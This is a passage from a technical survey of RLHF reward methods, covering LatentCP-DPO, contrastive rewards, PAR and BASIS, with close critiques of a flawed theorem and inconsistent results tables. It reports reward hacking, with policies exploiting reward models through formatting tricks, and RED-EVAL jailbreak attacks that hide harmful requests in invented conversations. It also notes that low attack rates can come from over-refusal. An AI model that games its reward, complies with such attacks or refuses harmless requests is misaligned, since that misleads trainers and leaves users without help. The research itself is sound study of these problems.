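Liu, Xu and colleagues (November 2026), in *LatentCP-DPO*, measure uncertainty about the labels instead. They train an initial policy with DPO on some of the labelled pairs and check its predictions on others. They use the results in conformal prediction, a statistical technique for calibrating predictions, to give each new pair a set of plausible labels. The set contains one label when the initial policy is confident enough and both when it is not. It includes the new pair's actual label with at least a chosen probability, provided the pair comes from the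 same source as those used for the check.

Each set of labels implies a range of possible reward differences. Training then uses pairs without labels and maximises the expected log-likelihood under the least favourable reward difference in that range. Let z be the gap in DPO scores in favour of the first answer. If only a preference for that answer is plausible, the objective for the pair is

log σ(z) − ε · max(z, 0),

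where ε is the share of opposite choices that the range still allows. This is highest when the predicted preference σ(z) equals 1 − ε, so with ε = 0.2 training aims for a preference of 80 per cent and no more. If both labels are plausible, the objective is log σ(−|z|), which is highest at a gap of zero. The method thus combines a bounded gap, as in IPO, with abstention on doubtful pairs.

Liu and colleagues prove that, if people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the true reward difference lies in the range with at least a chosen probability. They also bound the final policy's shortfall by the sum of three errors, from the limits of the policy network, the uncertainty in the calibrated sets and the finite number of unlabelled pairs. Only the third error is certain to vanish as unlabelled pairs are added, and they prove that the method's caution can leave a permanent bias. In a simulation,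 the shortfall shrank about twentyfold as the number of unlabelled pairs rose from 128 to a million, but it levelled off above zero.

The method responds to label noise and few labels, but not to distance from the data. Its objective depends only on the gap, so with a uniform reference policy it gives the policies (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) the same score. The bound reflects this through a multiplying coefficient, which grows when the pairs provide little information about the answers that candidate policies would give.

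The main experiment trained Qwen3-8B on rankings of six answers and measured how many of the 720 possible orderings each method's prediction sets had to include to reach a given level of coverage. LatentCP-DPO needed 372 on average, 2.8 per cent fewer than the 383 DPO needed. A method that weights DPO's pairs by the estimated reliability of their answers also needed 383. LatentCP-DPO ranked 66.6 per cent of pairs correctly and DPO 66.5 per cent, so the benefit on ordinary data was very small.

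The overfitting was clearer with noisy labels. Liu and colleagues flipped 20 per cent of the training labels in HelpSteer2 and trained a model with half a billion parameters. Between the fourth and eighth passes over the data, DPO's loss on the noisy labels fell from 0.33 to 0.11, while its loss on correct test labels rose from 0.68 to 0.73, above the 0.69 it would get by giving both responses even odds. Its test accuracy dropped from 57.1 to 54.1 per cent, while LatentCP-DPO's stayed at about 57.4 per cent.

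## Contrastive rewards: the procedure and its results

Noisy labels and limited data also harm the standard method by degrading its reward model. In March 2024, Shen and colleagues proposed contrastive rewards as a fix that takes little compute.

### The algorithm

Before reinforcement learning, the starting model, fine-tuned on example answers but not yet on preferences, writes k baseline answers to every training prompt. The trainer stores their average score and later subtracts it from the score of each new answer y to a prompt x:

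r_c(x,y) = r(x,y) − (1/k) Σ_j r(x,y_j),

where y_1, …, y_k are the baseline answers. Since all the extra sampling happens in advance, it does not hold up PPO.

Suppose the k = 5 baseline answers to the student's question about the late assignment score 0.6, 0.9, 1.2, 1.5 and 1.8, for an average of 1.2. A new answer that scores 2 gets a contrastive reward of 0.8, and one that scores 1 gets −0.2. On a harder prompt, the baseline answers might average −1.5, and a new answer that scores −0.7 would also get 0.8. Plain PPO would use a reward of 2 for the better new answer to the student and −0.7 for the answer to the harder prompt, although both improve on the starting model's average by the same amount.

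The subtraction also makes rewards smaller on average, which Shen and colleagues compare to lowering the learning rate. They compensate by multiplying the contrastive reward by

λ = (running mean of r) / (running mean of r_c).

If the original rewards have recently averaged 1.5 and the contrastive rewards 0.5, then λ is 3, and the rewards of 0.8 and −0.2 become 2.4 and −0.6. This ratio can be erratic early in training, when the policy still resembles the starting model and contrastive rewards average about zero. PPO then maximises the rescaled reward minus the usual KL penalty, which has a coefficient of 0.05.

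The baseline in contrastive rewards never changes during training, so late in a successful run most answers will beat it. GRPO's group average, by contrast, comes from the current policy's own answers, as *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) describes. For contrastive rewards, Shen and colleagues suggest running a second round with the trained policy as the new starting model, but left this for future work.

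### Five claimed benefits

According to Shen and colleagues, the subtraction penalises answers to prompts on which the reward model is uncertain and makes training more robust to the reward model's mistakes. They say it also encourages the policy to improve on the baseline answers, adjusts for the difficulty of the prompt and reduces the variance of PPO's updates. They support these claims with a theorem about a simplified case in which every reward is 0 or 1.

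Reinforcement learning methods usually subtract a baseline to reduce variance. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) notes that a baseline fixed for each prompt does not change the expected gradient when the policy trains on its own current answers. The claim about uncertainty is much less familiar, and the experiments compared whole training methods rather than testing it separately.

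### Results on three preference datasets

In the main experiments, the researchers trained Llama 7B on three human preference datasets. HH-RLHF has 161,000 conversations, split into helpful and harmless parts. OpenAI's summary dataset has 117,000 training examples, each with two summaries of a Reddit post. The third dataset, from PKU, concerns safety, and the researchers kept 95,000 training pairs in which the preferred answer was also labelled safe. They compared their method with the starting model, DPO, and PPO with the unmodified reward.

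For one set of results, GPT-4 compared the answers of two methods twice, once in each order. If its verdict changed with the order, the comparison counted as a tie. The results labelled as human are partly GPT-4's, because three people judged only the ties, deciding by majority, and GPT-4's consistent verdicts were kept.

The table shows how often contrastive rewards won, tied and lost against ordinary PPO, in per cent, as printed in the paper.

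| Prompts | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4, with people judging its ties |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, harmless | 21.7 / 67.6 / 10.7 | 32.4 / 52.9 / 14.7 |
| HH-RLHF, helpful | 20.6 / 68.6 / 10.8 | 58.0 / 7.0 / 35.0 |
| Summaries | 39.0 / 49.0 / 12.0 | 59.0 / 13.0 / 31.0 |
| PKU | 24.7 / 58.3 / 17.6 | 36.7 / 32.7 / 30.6 |

Shen and colleagues report an advantage of about 20 per cent over PPO in the human evaluation, which roughly matches the average lead in the right-hand column. Each of the first three rows is based on about 100 prompts, so the leads have standard errors of 7 to 9 percentage points. Taken at face value, the leads of 17.7 points on harmless prompts and 28 on summaries are too large to be chance. The PKU percentages are consistent with a sample of 300, but even with that many, the lead of 6.1 points could easily be chance.

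The figures are not fully reliable, however. The human row for summaries adds up to 103 per cent, as does the corresponding row in the paper's comparison of different values of k. GPT-4's comparison with the starting model on harmless prompts adds up to 103.9 per cent. The human row for helpful prompts is identical to the row for the comparison with DPO on summaries. This looks like a copying error, because the other human percentages for HH-RLHF fit a sample of 102 prompts and 58.0 does not. The comparison of values of k gives 48.0, 22.5 and 29.5 for helpful prompts, which would reduce the lead from 23 points to 18.5.

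Another pair of rows is hard to believe. In GPT-4's comparison of summaries, contrastive rewards had 61 wins, 36 ties and 3 losses against the starting model. After people judged the ties, the figures were 61, 7 and 32. If both rows are right, people decided 29 of the 36 ties in favor of the starting model and none in favor of contrastive rewards. Such a one-sided result would need an explanation, but a mistake in the table seems at least as likely.

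### Two reward models that disagree

The researchers also used two outside reward models, UltraRM-13B and PairRM, to evaluate larger samples of 500 prompts each for HH-RLHF and PKU and 200 for summaries. Each cell gives the percentage of prompts on which contrastive rewards won, first under UltraRM and then under PairRM.

| Rival | HH-RLHF | Summaries | PKU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 74.8 / 71.8 | 97.5 / 71.3 | 65.8 / 72.0 |
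| DPO | 75.2 / 70.5 | 80.0 / 68.3 | 66.8 / 70.3 |
| PPO | 54.4 / 77.2 | 74.0 / 75.5 | 51.8 / 76.3 |

When UltraRM is the judge, contrastive rewards have a clear advantage over PPO only on summaries. Their win rates on the other two datasets are 54.4 and 51.8 per cent. With 500 prompts, two equally good methods would often differ from an even split by 4 points, so the first result is borderline and the second is no evidence of a difference. When PairRM is the judge, the win rate is about 76 per cent on all three datasets, and contrastive rewards beat PPO more often than they beat the starting model. This suggests that PPO had made the model worse, whereas UltraRM's figures suggest that PPO was the strongest rival.

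Both judges were trained on UltraFeedback, so different training data cannot explain their disagreement. For the same reason, agreement between them would not have been fully independent evidence. GPT-4's verdicts fall between those of the two judges. In them, contrastive rewards lead PPO on every dataset, but on most datasets at least half of the prompts are ties.

Even the clearest UltraRM result is reported inconsistently. The main table gives contrastive rewards a win rate of 74.0 per cent against PPO on summaries and an average score of 6.824. In the comparison of different values of k, the number of baseline answers, that score appears with a win rate of 80.0 per cent at k = 5, while the 74.0 per cent win rate is for k = 1. The method wins comfortably either way, so here the mistake affects only the size of the effect.

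### Benchmarks with Mistral-7B

The researchers used Mistral-7B-Instruct as the starting model for two public benchmarks. On one of them, MT-Bench, which rates answers in multi-turn conversations, contrastive rewards scored 6.90, PPO 6.88, the starting model 6.83 and DPO 6.68. The lead of 0.02 over PPO is negligible, and while contrastive rewards did better on the first turn (7.28 against 7.15), PPO did better on the second (6.61 against 6.53). The researchers also write that their method beat Llama-2-70b-chat by "a big margin", but that model scored 6.86.

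The safety results are more impressive. RED-EVAL measures how often a model complies with harmful requests that an attacker words in various ways. On average, these attacks succeeded 4.3 per cent of the time with contrastive rewards, 11.6 with PPO, 16.1 with DPO and 47.2 with the starting model. Most of the advantage over PPO comes from the attack that was hardest to resist, which hides the request in an invented conversation. It succeeded 10.1 per cent of the time with contrastive rewards and 23.9 with PPO. DPO had slightly lower rates on the two easier attacks, although the paper says that contrastive rewards had the lowest rate on every attack.

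The rates for each kind of attack are at or near multiples of 0.005, which is consistent with a bank of 200 questions. With that many questions, the gap on the hardest attack is too large to come from the choice of questions. It could still come from an unusually good or bad training run, since the results don't show how much the rates vary between runs. A model can also have a low attack rate because it tends to refuse requests in general, and RED-EVAL does not measure how often a model refuses harmless ones.

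### How many baseline answers, and which prompts gain

An average of five scores is a steadier estimate of the starting model's level than a single score, so Shen and colleagues varied k, the number of scores averaged. They measured the lead over PPO in percentage points, with GPT-4 as the judge and people deciding its ties. They also used win rates from UltraRM.

| k | Lead, harmless | Lead, helpful | Lead, summaries | UltraRM, HH-RLHF | UltraRM, summaries | UltraRM, PKU |
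|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.7 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 49.2% | 74.0% | 51.4% |
| 3 | 11.7 | 14.7 | 15.0 | 52.4% | 81.0% | 51.4% |
| 5 | 17.7 | 18.5 | 28.0 | 54.4% | 80.0% | 51.8% |

They conclude that more baseline answers generally help. The results on helpful prompts fit that conclusion, but the number of baseline answers made little difference on PKU, and one worked better than three on harmless prompts. Most of these differences could be due to chance.

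The column for summaries has a worse problem: it lists apparent losses as gains. Read in the same order as the other rows, the underlying percentages are 42 wins and 45 losses for k = 1, and 34 wins and 49 losses for k = 3, which would be net losses of 3 and 15 points. The wins and losses may have been swapped, since UltraRM preferred the new method in both cases, but the paper alone is not enough to determine which version is right.

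The researchers also grouped the prompts by how well the baseline answers had scored. In all three datasets, contrastive rewards tended to raise reward more on prompts that the starting model had handled badly. Part of this pattern would appear under any training method, because bad answers leave more room for improvement and an average that is low partly by chance tends to rise when measured again. Only gains beyond those of ordinary PPO on the same prompts can be credited to the subtraction.

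This finding is also hard to reconcile with the claimed adjustment for difficulty. In the theoretical argument, the adjustment gives hard prompts less weight so that questions that may have no good answer affect training less. Yet the researchers present larger gains on hard prompts as a strength of the method. A method could give hard prompts less weight and still improve more on them if easy prompts had little room for improvement, but the experiment did not examine this.

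### Revisions, replications and descendants

Shen and colleagues posted both versions of the preprint in March 2024, two days apart. The second version still contains the inconsistent figures. Both language models date from 2023, so the results are now mainly of historical interest, and nobody appears to have published an independent replication.

The closest descendant is Preference as Reward (PAR), a method proposed by Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. PAR applies the logistic function to each difference before averaging:

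r_PAR(x,y) = (1/k) Σ_j σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y_j)).

The PAR reward is the average probability, under the Bradley–Terry model, that the new answer would beat a baseline answer. With the five baseline scores from the email example, an answer scoring 2 gets a PAR reward of 0.68. Raising an answer's score from 6 to 10 increases its contrastive reward from 4.8 to 8.8, but its PAR reward only from 0.991 to just under 1. Unlike contrastive rewards, PAR therefore removes most of the incentive to seek extreme scores.

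In their main test, Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B on UltraFeedback with PPO and compared the results with the starting model on AlpacaEval 2, using DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. After one pass over the data, the model trained with the unmodified reward won only 0.1 per cent of comparisons, adjusted for length, because it had learned to exploit the reward model. The model trained with PAR won 70.8 per cent, and the one trained with rewards rescaled to a fixed range won 67.0 per cent. Fu and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.005, a tenth of the one that Shen and colleagues used, and found that a stronger KL penalty also reduced the exploitation. The collapse of ordinary PPO is therefore partly a result of the weak penalty.

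The study did not include plain contrastive rewards in its comparison, so it does not replicate the 2024 results. The most similar methods it tested did poorly. Subtracting a running mean shared by all prompts and dividing by the standard deviation gave a win rate of 0.03 per cent. Subtracting a high baseline score for each prompt and then taking the logarithm of the logistic function gave 47.6 per cent, slightly below the starting model.

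Subtracting the baseline did matter within PAR. Applying the logistic function to the raw score performed much worse, even when PAR used only one baseline answer. Fu and colleagues explain that the subtraction puts early rewards near zero, where the logistic curve is steepest and differences between answers have the most effect. This explanation does not apply to plain contrastive rewards, which do not use a logistic function. Fu and colleagues also found that one baseline answer worked about as well as ten, which gives some reason to doubt that the differences between k = 1 and k = 5 in the 2024 experiments were real.

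On HH-RLHF, PAR kept PPO from collapsing with Gemma and Llama models, but it made little difference for Qwen3-4B-Base, where ordinary PPO remained stable. It also helped less with GRPO. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR barely improves the best checkpoint of a run and mainly makes it less important to stop training at the right moment. A comparison with PPO at a single point in training, as in their benchmark test, can therefore exaggerate how much a modified reward helps.

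A newer method uses baseline answers for a narrower purpose. Gong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, train models on problems with checkable solutions. Like contrastive rewards, their method has the starting model answer each prompt in advance and scores the answers. It then uses the formula for the KL-penalised optimum to estimate how well an improved policy would do:

V_β(x) = E_ref[r · exp(r/β)] / E_ref[exp(r/β)],

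where E_ref is the average over the starting model's answers. If 30 per cent of those answers are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate is 0.34 for β = 5, 0.54 for β = 1 and 0.98 for β = 0.2. At every training step, the method chooses the β that best fits the current rewards, so the baseline can rise as the policy improves. It also refines each estimate with the rewards for other prompts in the batch.

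With one new answer per prompt, the resulting baselines had 69 per cent less squared error than those of REINFORCE++, which uses one average for the whole batch. They were also more accurate than GRPO's baselines, which used eight answers per prompt. Gong and colleagues do not discuss contrastive rewards in their review of related work, so the resemblance may be a coincidence. They present the subtraction only as a way to reduce variance and do not claim that it penalises uncertainty.

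## Whether subtracting a baseline penalises uncertainty

Shen and colleagues claim that contrastive rewards penalise uncertainty, based on a theorem about a simplified case. In this case, every answer is either right or wrong, the reward model scores it 1 or 0, and a single baseline answer replaces the average of several. The reward model has two error rates on a given prompt: c₀ is the probability that a wrong answer scores 1, and c₁ is the probability that a right answer scores 0.

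Let r be the new answer's score, r_base the baseline answer's score and p the probability that the new answer is right. Theorem 3.1 gives the average contrastive reward as

E[r − r_base] = (1 − c₀ − c₁) · P(r ≠ r_base) · (2p − 1).

Its only stated condition is that the two scores are independent, given whether the new answer is right.

The first factor is 1 for a perfect reward model and 0 for one that performs at chance. Shen and colleagues conclude that a prompt has less influence on training when the reward model is unreliable on it, which is what they mean by penalising uncertainty. If the error rates are the same for every prompt, the factor is constant. They consider a constant factor irrelevant to maximising reward, so they also claim robustness to noise. They interpret the second factor as encouraging answers that differ from the baseline, and the third as giving hard prompts less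 weight.

The last two readings are doubtful even if the formula is right. An answer can differ from the baseline by being worse. The third factor is also negative whenever p is below one half, so on a hard prompt it would reverse the sign of the average reward instead of just shrinking it.

### Testing the theorem

The theorem is false as stated. Suppose the reward model is perfect, the policy is right half the time and the starting model always fails. The new answers then score 0.5 on average and the baseline answers always score 0, so the average contrastive reward is 0.5, but the theorem's formula gives 1 × 0.5 × 0 = 0. The theorem's condition holds in this case, because the baseline score never varies and is therefore independent of everything else.

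Other cases with a perfect reward model and independent answers show further errors:

| Policy right | Baseline right | True average of r − r_base | Theorem 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.19 |
| 40% | 10% | 0.30 | −0.08 |

The formula gives a positive reward in the second row, where the policy has not improved, and a negative reward in the third, where the policy has become four times as likely to be right.

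The mistake is in the step of the proof that works out how often the baseline answer scores 1. Shen and colleagues split the calculation into cases where the two scores agree and cases where they differ, then assume that agreement is equally likely whether the new answer is right or wrong. This assumption is not among the theorem's conditions, and it fails in the first row of the table, where the scores always agree when the new answer is wrong and never when it is right. If the baseline answer is independent of the new one and the reward model is better than guessing, the assumption holds only when baseline answers score 1 exactly half the time.

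The proof also swaps the two error rates, using c₀ where its definitions give c₁ and vice versa. With the symbols corrected, the factor 1 − c₀ − c₁ appears only if the rates are equal. The theorem holds when both conditions are met, but nothing suggests that real baselines meet them.

Shen and colleagues do not appear to have published a corrected proof. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) still describe contrastive rewards as penalising uncertainty, although they object that the method lacks a formal model of noise.

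### A formula that holds

A correct version takes only a few steps. A new answer scores 1 if it is right and the reward model accepts it, or if it is wrong and the reward model accepts it by mistake. Its average score is therefore

p(1 − c₁) + (1 − p)c₀ = c₀ + (1 − c₀ − c₁)p.

If errors are equally common for baseline answers, their average score has the same form, with p_base in place of p. Subtracting one from the other gives

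E[r − r_base] = (1 − c₀ − c₁)(p − p_base).

El Mansouri and colleagues derive the same product in their analysis of GRPO, where the current policy's own average serves as the baseline.

The next table shows what happens when p = 0.8, p_base = 0.5 and both error rates rise from 0.1 to 0.4. The last two columns give the average difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer to the same prompt.

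| Both error rates | Average raw reward | Average contrastive reward | Right minus wrong, raw | Right minus wrong, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Prompts on which the reward model is unreliable have less influence on training, but this is just as true of ordinary PPO. The policy doesn't choose its prompts. It can only make some answers to a prompt more likely than others, and this depends on the difference between their rewards, which shrinks equally with and without the baseline. The averages seem to support Shen and colleagues, since the contrastive reward falls by three quarters and the raw reward by only a quarter, but they don't determine which answers the policy learns to prefer.

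Uncertainty moves the average contrastive reward towards zero, whether the average starts above or below it, so this change is not a penalty in the usual sense either. If the policy were right only 20 per cent of the time, the average would rise from −0.24 to −0.06 as the error rates went up. A pessimistic method would instead lower the value of uncertain options.

Each error rate in this analysis also applies to a whole prompt, while over-optimisation involves particular answers unlike those in the preference data. Suppose two replies to the student's question about the late assignment, one ordinary and one very strange, both score 2. With a baseline of 1.2, both get a contrastive reward of 0.8, however unreliable the strange reply's score may be.

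### Why the baseline cancels

The same conclusion holds for any scores, not just 0 and 1. Let b(x) be the baseline for a prompt x. With contrastive rewards, the KL-penalised objective for that prompt is

E[r(x,y) − b(x)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) − b(x).

Subtracting the baseline lowers the objective by b(x) for every policy, so it cannot change which policy is best, even when the network can represent only some policies.

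It also leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged. That gradient is the average of (r(x,y) − b(x)) ∇log π(y|x) over the policy's answers, where ∇ is the derivative with respect to the network's weights. The baseline's contribution is

−b(x) Σ_y π(y|x) ∇log π(y|x) = −b(x) Σ_y ∇π(y|x) = −b(x) ∇1 = 0.

The first step uses the identity π · ∇log π = ∇π, and the second uses the fact that the probabilities sum to one. The proof requires a baseline that does not depend on the sampled answer. The answers must also come from the policy in training, or the algorithm must correct for the difference. If the algorithm trains on another model's answers without this correction, the baseline can change the direction of the update.

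An experiment from a month before Shen and colleagues' preprint fits this result. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) used PPO to make a small PaLM 2 model more helpful. In one test they subtracted a reference score for each prompt and changed nothing else, and the model performed the same as with the raw reward. The reference was an estimate of the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on that prompt rather than their average, but the proof covers both.

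### What noise does to training

Although the baseline cancels, the factor 1 − c₀ − c₁ does not. Statisticians call it Youden's index. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed its effect on GRPO when an imperfect checker marks each answer as right or wrong. If the index is positive, wrong answers gradually disappear. If it is zero, the model does not learn systematically, and if it is negative, wrong answers replace right ones. The same threshold appeared when they trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python code with deliberately corrupted rewards. In their mathematical model, noise that leaves the index positive slows learning but doesn't change the final accuracy.

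That analysis leaves out the KL penalty. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that with a fixed penalty, noise also lowers the accuracy that training converges to. Even if noise shrinks all rewards by the same factor, it makes the penalty relatively stronger. Suppose the reference policy is right half the time and β = 0.2. Under the ordinary objective, the optimal policy is right 98 per cent of the time when both error rates are 0.1, but only 73 per cent of the time when both are 0.4. Shen and colleagues' argument for robustness therefore fails for their own method, which includes a KL penalty.

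El Mansouri and colleagues also measured the effect with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group's average but does not divide by the standard deviation. They trained Qwen3-0.6B on the GSM8K word problems and flipped some rewards at random. Accuracy fell from 74.3 per cent with clean rewards to 69.4 per cent when 10 per cent of wrong answers and 20 per cent of right ones got the wrong reward, and to 48.4 per cent when those rates were 40 and 50 per cent. All these runs subtracted a baseline, so the subtraction did not protect the policy from noise.

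Their remedy is to estimate the error rates and replace each score r with

(r − c₀)/(1 − c₀ − c₁).

Dr. GRPO's subtraction removes the c₀ in the numerator, so the correction just divides the rewards by Youden's index. At error rates of 40 and 50 per cent, this makes the rewards ten times larger, and it raised accuracy from 48.4 to 56.3 per cent. With a real reward model that rejected 39 per cent of right answers and accepted 2 per cent of wrong ones, the correction raised Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy from 52.5 to 59.2 per cent.

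The least reliable reward models get the largest multipliers, which is the opposite of penalising uncertainty. Amplification makes sense for random errors, because they average out over many answers, but if a reward model consistently overrates a certain kind of strange answer, amplification would make the overrating worse. Part of the gain may also come from weakening the KL penalty relative to the reward. With light artificial noise, the corrected Llama model reached 71.0 per cent, above the 65.7 per cent it achieved with clean rewards, so the correction must have done more than cancel the noise.

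### What the subtraction can change in practice

The baseline does matter in real training, which estimates the gradient from a limited number of sampled answers. Suppose the policy writes the polite email (score 2) and the rude one (score 1) half the time each. The network computes a number for each answer, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. In the gradient estimate for the polite answer's logit, each sampled polite answer adds half its reward, and each sampled rude answer subtracts half its reward.

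With raw rewards, a polite answer contributes 1 and a rude one contributes −0.5, for an average of 0.25. With a baseline of 1.2, the contributions are 0.4 and 0.1, so the average is still 0.25, but the variance is 25 times smaller. With raw rewards, sampling a rude answer makes rudeness more likely because its score is positive, and the larger updates from polite answers outweigh this only over many samples. With the baseline, sampling either answer makes politeness more likely.

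The benefit in PPO should be smaller, because PPO already subtracts the critic's estimate of the expected reward. A perfect critic would lower its estimate by exactly b(x) and leave every advantage unchanged. So the subtraction can help only to the extent that the critic is inaccurate. It means the critic doesn't have to learn how the average score varies from prompt to prompt. But Shen and colleagues initialise their critic from the reward model, so its first estimates probably reflect raw scores, and training has to correct them.

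The baseline can also affect training through clipping. PPO stops encouraging an answer with a positive advantage once its probability has risen by more than 20 per cent, and stops discouraging one with a negative advantage once its probability has fallen by more than that. Without a critic, the raw scores of 2 and 1 would both be positive advantages. Subtracting 1.2 makes the rude answer's advantage negative, so the limit on decreases applies to it instead. The proof that the baseline cancels does not cover these limits.

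The rescaling factor λ matters more because it changes the optimum. Multiplying the reward by λ is equivalent to dividing the KL coefficient by λ. With λ = 3, Shen and colleagues' coefficient of 0.05 acts like one of 0.017. In the email example with β = 1, the same factor would raise the polite answer's optimal probability from 73 to 95 per cent. Their comparison with PPO may therefore partly reflect a difference in the strength of the KL penalty.

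The factor λ restores the running mean of the raw rewards, so it also reverses the fall in the average that looked like a penalty. If every prompt were like the example prompt with p = 0.8, λ would be 3.1 at the lower error rates and 9.3 at the higher ones, and the averages of 0.24 and 0.06 would return to 0.74 and 0.56.

Finally, λ depends on the overall level of the scores, which preference labels do not determine. If raw rewards average 1.5 and contrastive rewards 0.5, λ is 3. Adding 100 to every score leaves the contrastive rewards unchanged but increases λ to 203. The published formula also allows λ to become negative. Subtracting 2 from every original score changes λ to −1, and training would then favour the worse answers.

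### Baselines from the current policy

REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) samples several answers to a prompt from the current policy and uses the average score of the others as each answer's baseline. As Lambert explains in his textbook on RLHF, leaving out the answer's own score makes the baseline independent of that answer, so the gradient estimate is unbiased. *Back to Basics* (2024), which applied the method to human feedback, reports that it works much better than a moving average of past rewards but requires more sampling during training. Contrastive rewards avoid this extra sampling because their baseline is fixed in advance.

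GRPO includes the answer's own score in the average, which by itself makes little difference because it multiplies every advantage in a group of k answers by the same factor, (k − 1)/k. For example, if four answers score 2, 1.4, 0.8 and 0.6, the best one is 1.07 above the average of the other three and 0.8 above the average of all four, which is three quarters as much.

GRPO's next step, dividing the result by the standard deviation s of the group's scores, matters more. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that for large groups the reward term becomes the gain in average reward divided by s. Multiplying the whole objective by s gives an equivalent objective with the undivided reward and a KL coefficient of βs. If half the answers to a prompt score 1 and the rest 0, s is 0.5. If only 1 per cent score 1, s is about 0.1, so the KL penalty on that prompt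 is about a fifth as strong relative to the reward.

For a group of two, the answer with the higher score always gets an advantage of 1 and the other gets −1. Scores of 1.50 and 1.51 therefore give the same advantages as scores of 0 and 5. A gap of 0.01 may well be smaller than the reward model's typical error, so dividing by the standard deviation can magnify noise.

When scores are simply right or wrong, dividing by their standard deviation does not compensate for noise. Rad and colleagues show that the average advantage of a right answer exceeds that of a wrong one by (1 − c₀ − c₁)/s, where c₀ and c₁ are the scorer's two error rates and s is the standard deviation of the noisy scores. When the policy is right 80 per cent of the time, this gap falls from 1.82 to 0.40 as both error rates rise from 0.1 to 0.4. That is slightly more than the fourfold drop that occurs without the division.

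GRPO also estimates the KL divergence differently, which moves its final policy away from the usual optimum. Vojnovic and Yun find that GRPO recovers the usual optimum if it subtracts the group average without dividing by s and uses the standard KL penalty. The shift therefore comes from the division by s and the KL estimate, which agrees with the proof above that subtracting the average leaves the optimum unchanged.

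Small groups also introduce bias. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on noisy checkers, reports that comparing answers with their group underestimates advantages on hard prompts and overestimates them on easy ones. Groups in which every answer gets the same score provide no gradient, so on a hard prompt only groups with at least one success affect training. If the policy succeeds 1 per cent of the time, a right answer should have an advantage of 0.99 before any division. But in a group of eight with at least one success, the average is at least 0.125, so the measured advantage is at most 0.875.

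### Curved rewards do move the optimum

The baseline cancels because it enters the reward by simple subtraction. If the trainer then applies a curved function to the result, the baseline determines where on the curve each answer falls. Wang and colleagues use

u(x,y) = log σ(r(x,y) − r_ref(x)),

where r_ref is the score of a reference answer that counts as good enough. Under the Bradley–Terry model, u is the log-probability that people would prefer the new answer to the reference. The optimal policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by this preference probability raised to the power 1/β, then rescales the results to sum to one.

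Fu and colleagues' PAR uses σ without the logarithm. The table shows the polite email's optimal probability (in per cent) for three reference scores, with β = 1 and the same starting odds as before.

| Reference score | Plain subtraction | Log of σ | σ (PAR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 73 | 50 | 50 |
| 1.2 | 73 | 61 | 56 |
| 5 | 73 | 73 | 51 |

Plain subtraction gives 73 per cent whatever the reference. With a very low reference, the logarithmic reward and PAR each give the two answers nearly equal values, because both answers easily beat the reference. With a high reference, the logarithmic reward behaves almost like the raw reward, while PAR again gives the two answers nearly equal values, because both almost certainly lose to the reference.

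Both methods are meant to flatten the reward at the top. In an example from Wang and colleagues, two answers have a 99 and a 99.9 per cent chance of beating the reference. Training on the raw reward with β = 1 multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first by about ten, while training on the logarithmic version raises it by only 1 per cent. Wang and colleagues doubt that a reward model can reliably distinguish between two such answers.

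Wang and colleagues tested their method on helpfulness and harmlessness separately, with several strengths of KL penalty. It beat the raw reward at every distance from the starting model, according to both a larger PaLM 2 model and a separate reward model. The policies also relied less on known tricks, such as formatting answers as lists or telling people to consult a professional. Subtracting the reference without the curve made no difference, as described above, and the curve without a reference for each prompt did worse than the raw reward. The separate reward model was trained on the same preference data, so it might share some of the original reward model's mistakes.

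The method finished slightly behind the starting model in Fu and colleagues' comparison, which used a single weak KL penalty. The logarithmic version has no lower limit, so very bad answers can still produce large negative rewards, whereas PAR's reward stays between 0 and 1. Fu and colleagues also found that the reward model's estimated probability that an answer beats the baseline followed the judge's verdicts up to about 0.8, but less closely above that. This supports limiting the reward for very high scores.

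Fu and colleagues suggest that PAR works largely by keeping the critic stable. They prove that it limits the variance of the total reward, but with their discount factor of 0.999 the limit is one million, which is too loose to explain the stability. Their experiments are better evidence but mixed. With A2C, another algorithm that uses a critic, the raw reward left Gemma2-2B with a win rate of 40 per cent, compared with about 74 for PAR. With GRPO, which has no critic, both rewards were stable for that model. Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, was stable with A2C, but with GRPO the raw reward's win rate fell from about 68 to 52 per cent, while PAR finished near 62.

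GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which may also explain why PAR generally helps it less. When every answer in a group easily beats the baseline, PAR compresses their rewards into a narrow range just below 1, and the division spreads them out again. In a group of two, PAR would have no effect, because the advantages are 1 and −1 for any function that preserves the order of the scores. Fu and colleagues used groups of five, where some of PAR's effect can remain.

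Two answers to the same prompt with the same score get the same reward under either curve, so neither curve measures uncertainty. Averaging over several reward models can change that. Suppose two models give one answer scores of 0 and 4, and both give another answer a 2. With a baseline of 1.2, the average contrastive reward is 0.8 for both answers. The average of log σ is −0.76 for the disputed answer and −0.37 for the other, because log σ falls more when the score drops from 2 to 0 than it rises when the score increases from 2 to 4.

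## Measuring uncertainty and subtracting it from the reward

Differences between reward models' scores for the same answer provide information that no single score contains. The most direct way to use this information is to train several reward models, measure the spread of their scores for each answer, and lower the reward where the spread is large. Unlike contrastive rewards, this method produces a penalty that can differ between two answers to the same prompt.

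### Three rules for combining scores

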